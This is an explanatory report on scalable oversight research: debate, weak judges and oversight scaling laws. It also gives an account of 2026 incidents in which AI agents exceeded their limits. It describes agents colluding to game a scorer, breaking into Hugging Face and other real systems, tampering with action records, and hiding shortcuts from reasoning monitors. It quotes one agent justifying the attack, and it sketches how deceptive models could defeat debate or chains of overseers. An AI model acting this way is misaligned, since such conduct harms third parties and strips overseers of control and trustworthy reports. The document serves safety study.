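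### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging early results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a software tool showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine.

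The researchers compared debate with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Access to the story | 93 | At least 89 (estimate) |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The theory of debate predicts this, because a skilled debater is also skilled at exposing false claims. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When the researchers kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75 per cent confident, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were correct. An overseer who can leave some questions undecided could therefore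 be considerably safer.

These debaters were stronger than the judges only because they had read the story, and a judge could have caught up by reading it for half an hour. The judges also needed the quotation tool, because without it they could not have detected a debater who invented a different story.

### When everyone has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges consistently did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. Weaker judges then did little or no better with a debate, and the weakest judge did worse.

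The researchers also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In debates, judges rejected more of the stronger model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. This tradeoff may be worthwhile in training, because approving wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a rule that would predict when debate helps. In their version, one strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from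 wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic was added.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a debate. They could also save money by ending the debate after the critic's opening statement, which produced nearly all the benefit. Further rounds added no measurable benefit.

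Very weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. Cooperation spares the judge from choosing between two sophisticated arguments, but it is a poor safeguard if both advisers are deceptive, because they can agree on something false.

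### Human judges in 2026

Most of these judges were AI models standing in for people. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments withheld no information from the judges, whose only disadvantage was their own lack of knowledge.

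Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while questioning a single adviser did not help. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent, so about half of the gain only brought the judges up to chance. Groups of judges reached 65 per cent when the researchers combined their verdicts in a weighted vote.

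AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that replaced human judges with AI models to save money might lose the benefit it had measured with human judges.

Human judges have their own weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, extra length, faulty logic or a misleading early emphasis, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

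The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6 points do not measure the effect of jargon or padding in an average debate. But training selects in a similar way, because a model rewarded for each win will tend to keep whatever style sways its judge.

Debate also depends on people finding the truth more convincing than a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false claims in conversation. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answers, and truth had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI model than when it was a person. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. These people had no second AI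 model to point out the falsehoods, so the result is not direct evidence against debate, but it suggests that debate relies heavily on the opposing debater to expose them.

### Training against a judge

A judge that is right most of the time may still train a stronger model badly, because training gives the model thousands of chances to discover when the judge is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

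Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's own comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The best accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the real answers. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the model trained without a critic and the one trained on real answers. (Burns and colleagues measured the gap from the weak supervisor's own score, so their percentages are not comparable with this one.) More usefully, accuracy stayed near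 its peak instead of declining. A developer without an answer key cannot see a decline begin and would not know when to stop training.

The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because in early trials it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was criticising. Letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage. The researchers think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way, although a short word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

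### Elo scores for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability widens, which none of the experiments above shows. They used four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it: a party game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, a debate, a search by the overseer for hidden faults in computer code, and a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from the company that built it.

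Many AI models played both the overseer and the system under oversight, and each received a separate Elo score for each role in each game. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, converts the difference between an overseer's score and its opponent's into the overseer's probability of success. The researchers then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. When two models' ratings there differ by 400 points, people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

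They expected a model's score in a game to stay flat until the model reaches some minimum ability, because below that it cannot play at all. Above the minimum, the score should rise steadily with ability, though it may level off once the model plays so well that extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. Between those limits, the slope of score against ability shows how much each role benefits from greater ability.

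The slopes varied a great deal. In debate and in the escape story, more able models made better overseers but were hardly any better at defeating oversight. In the code game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. From the fitted lines, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Finding the secret enemy | 13.5% |
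| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing the escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is by far the highest of the four figures, but it is barely better than no oversight because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, guessing almost never wins. All four figures assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps, and the estimates are lower for stronger systems.

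The risk also accumulates if people have to repeat the process. If each new system carries a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control, and a company introduces one every month, the chance of still being in control after n months is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to one half after 69 months, or a little under six years. If the company introduced one system a year, it would take 69 years.

### Chains of overseers

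People might avoid a large capability gap between overseer and system by working in stages. They would first oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to oversee a slightly better one, and so on. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances of failure, because the chain works only if every step does.

A simplified version of the model that Engels and colleagues use shows which effect wins. Suppose that scores in both roles rise point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of a points over a system exactly as able as itself. If n equal steps cross a total gap of g points, the chance that all of them succeed is

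[1/(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success if the overseer has a 600-point advantage | Success if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 40 | 46% | Less than 0.001% |

If the overseer has the advantage, a chain of four steps is nearly three times as likely to succeed as a single step. Beyond four, the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of making each step easier. Without the advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, however small, so a chain does worse than a single step. A chain therefore helps only with tasks that already favour the overseer, such as checking a factorisation. Even then, a 68 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a superintelligence would be alarmingly low.

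Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight and calculated how chains of them would perform. Burns and colleagues had tested an actual chain in 2023, with two models of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. The chain clearly improved results on chess puzzles, where supervision had worked much better across small gaps in ability than across large ones. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

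The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If an overseer wrongly approves a deceptive system at the second step, that system becomes the overseer at the third and might deliberately approve an equally deceptive successor. In a real chain, one mistake could therefore cause every later step to fail, and the final report might still show no problems.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

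Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about supervising a superintelligence. First, their strong models had probably seen human answers to similar questions in their training text, so the weak labels only had to bring out that knowledge. Training text won't contain answers that only a superintelligence can find. Second, a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to give the answers its human supervisor would give, including the wrong ones. The strong models in the experiment had no similar practice at predicting the small models that supervised them.

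They tested the first worry on a small scale with image recognition. A strong vision model trained on unlabeled pictures still did significantly better than the older, weaker model that supervised it. Its knowledge was not copied from human answers, though people could have named the objects themselves.

The experiments are closer to one plausible use, in which a company might have last year's model judge this year's, as in the Google DeepMind study. The gap in ability would then be roughly the size researchers can already test. If each model judged the next, people would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge. Researchers also need questions with known answers to check whether oversight worked, but people would most want a superintelligence's help with questions nobody has been able to answer.

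The larger doubt is whether debate would work with deceptive models. Khan and colleagues warn that it might not, and note that their own debaters had been through training that encourages honesty. A model that argues for a falsehood only because the rules assign it that side may lie less convincingly than a deceptive model would, which would make the truth look easier to defend than it is.

The 2026 Google DeepMind study included a mild test of this. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training soon overcame the solver's instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual level. The misleading critic kept inventing errors and the weakened judge kept accepting them. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model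 has acquired on its own. The model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained to conceal an objective is a closer stand-in for a model with such a goal.

A deceptive model could defeat each method. In weak-to-strong training, it could give good answers wherever it expected a check and different ones elsewhere, and its measured share of the gap would still be high. In a debate, two copies of the same model might work together against the judge, which Engels and colleagues leave out of their game. Rewarding only the winner gives each copy a reason to expose the other, but that may not be enough if both care more about something they would gain after training. Developers could make secret agreements harder to reach by having models from different companies debate each other, though models trained on much the same text may share blind spots.

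## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer) were taking a test at OpenAI when they found a way to exchange messages. Without any researcher asking them to, they used it to plan how to fool the program that would score them. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were far from superintelligent, but they were too fast and too numerous for their overseers to follow.

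The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them records of about 1,300 agents' work and could remove confidential details from what they published.

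### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of text. The instructions rule out any other method. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, isolated from one another and from the internet, and let some of them run for days.

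Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

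On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software. It left a request for help where they could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others set up personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing risky actions and digital signatures to prevent impersonation.

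The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to deceive this second check, which OpenAI was not running.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

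Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for private data at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not check its work in detail. By its count, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared computers. This fits Carlsmith's argument that power is useful for almost any objective, since the agents' objective was only to pass a test.

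On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents gained control of a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They copied private data and four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them took part.

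Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted in its reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But a search of the records found no agent that tried to alert a person and only three to six that considered it.

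Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by ending their runs early, or risked crashing them, so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels during training. Companies that plan to have AI systems guard one another therefore can't assume that copies of a model will compete just because each has its own task.

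### When people noticed

OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and the agents' use of an earlier message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
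| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared software service, which they had already taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

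Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened. The company learned what its agents had done nine days after they first got in, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. As at Three Mile Island, people had seen earlier signs, but their significance had not reached the people who could have acted. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

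Chance may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. As a result, activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face removed the rest.

The alert on 19 July concerned agents based on a different unreleased model. They had found keys that earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI then shut down the research model and others in its family, and reported that the shutdown was complete by 23 July. Six days later it found one more version still running and shut it down. People could stop the models once they understood what was happening, but even then they didn't immediately know where every version was.

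### Claude models that discounted the evidence

OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real, but Anthropic's Claude models were in a more confusing position when they attacked real organisations during separate tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases. In each, the prompt described the task as an exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the model to the real internet.

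In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

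Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could understand the evidence and that working towards the goal had biased its judgement.

An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was discovered later, and Anthropic has examined it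 less closely.

### Failures of set-up and failures of aims

A mistake by the overseers and a fault in the model contributed to nearly every incident:

| Incident | Fault in the set-up | Fault in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, a service that linked isolated agents, and warnings that led to too little action | Most agents joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task |
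| Claude Mythos 5 and the software library | An accidental internet connection and a prompt that denied it | Explained away strong evidence that the harm was real |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The same | Misread the evidence, but stopped after recognising its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same, and a fictional target with a real company's name | Did not check whether it had permission |

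Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. That is probably right, but the models were also at fault, because a more careful model would have stopped. In the editing experiments, Opus 4.7 often held back when it received better information about what it was allowed to do, so its attack was closer to a misunderstanding. Mythos 5 mostly continued even with better information, which suggests a fault in what it was trying to do.

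In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

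Faults in a set-up can also produce faults in a model. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused mainly by impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. But its review of earlier training found that the models had been learning similar habits for some time. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Badly built exercises had taught the model to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around.

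The models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, or to get credit for completing them, and they treated restrictions as part of the problem to be solved. No investigator found that they were pursuing a hidden goal. They were not reliably better than people at understanding their situation. OpenAI's agents, for example, were wrong about the scorer and repeatedly mispredicted when their computers would restart. Their advantages were speed, numbers, persistence and skill at finding software flaws, and these were enough to defeat limits that had seemed adequate.

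### What the overseers could see

The models left enough evidence for people to study the incidents in detail afterwards, but too much for anyone to read in full. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of words. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyze them, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the two models in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators never caught it lying but were not confident that they would have. Cotra, one of the three investigators, had described a somewhat similar problem in her example of the eight-year-old heir.

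The agents had also tampered with the evidence by putting false command results in at least 96 of the records, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had restricted the inquiry to a short period and seven questions. The investigators had no access to the research model and could not examine how its behaviour arose in training.

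Anthropic had similar trouble. It first searched about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents in July. In August, it found a fourth while collecting records for METR, then used automated scans to search 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also had to correct its July explanation that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

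Automated monitors can make the same mistake. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation and concluded that no one was being harmed. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Written reasoning is still some of the best evidence available, but developers can spoil it by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. A passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* gives the results:

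| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning associated with shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 came without telltale words in the reasoning. By the end there were 126 shortcuts, and about 46 came without them, roughly four times as many as at the start. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the telltale words stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave them out.

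Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid penalising its models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why the agents tampered with the records of their actions but not with their reasoning. If so, the investigators could see the agents' motives partly because OpenAI had avoided penalising what the agents wrote there.

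### The companies' responses

OpenAI has reduced its research systems' access to the internet and strengthened the barriers around its agents. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to all work that involves tools. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

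OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, and a faster alarm helps only if people act on it, which they did not do on 27 June. Thirty minutes may also become too long, because agents working fifty times as fast as people, like the company in Aguirre's example, could do 25 hours of human work in that time.

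Anthropic announced its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has tightened the isolation of its tests, added monitoring and set conditions for outside partners that run models without the usual safeguards. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real system.

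### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic nevertheless thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the models were probably not very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them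 to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
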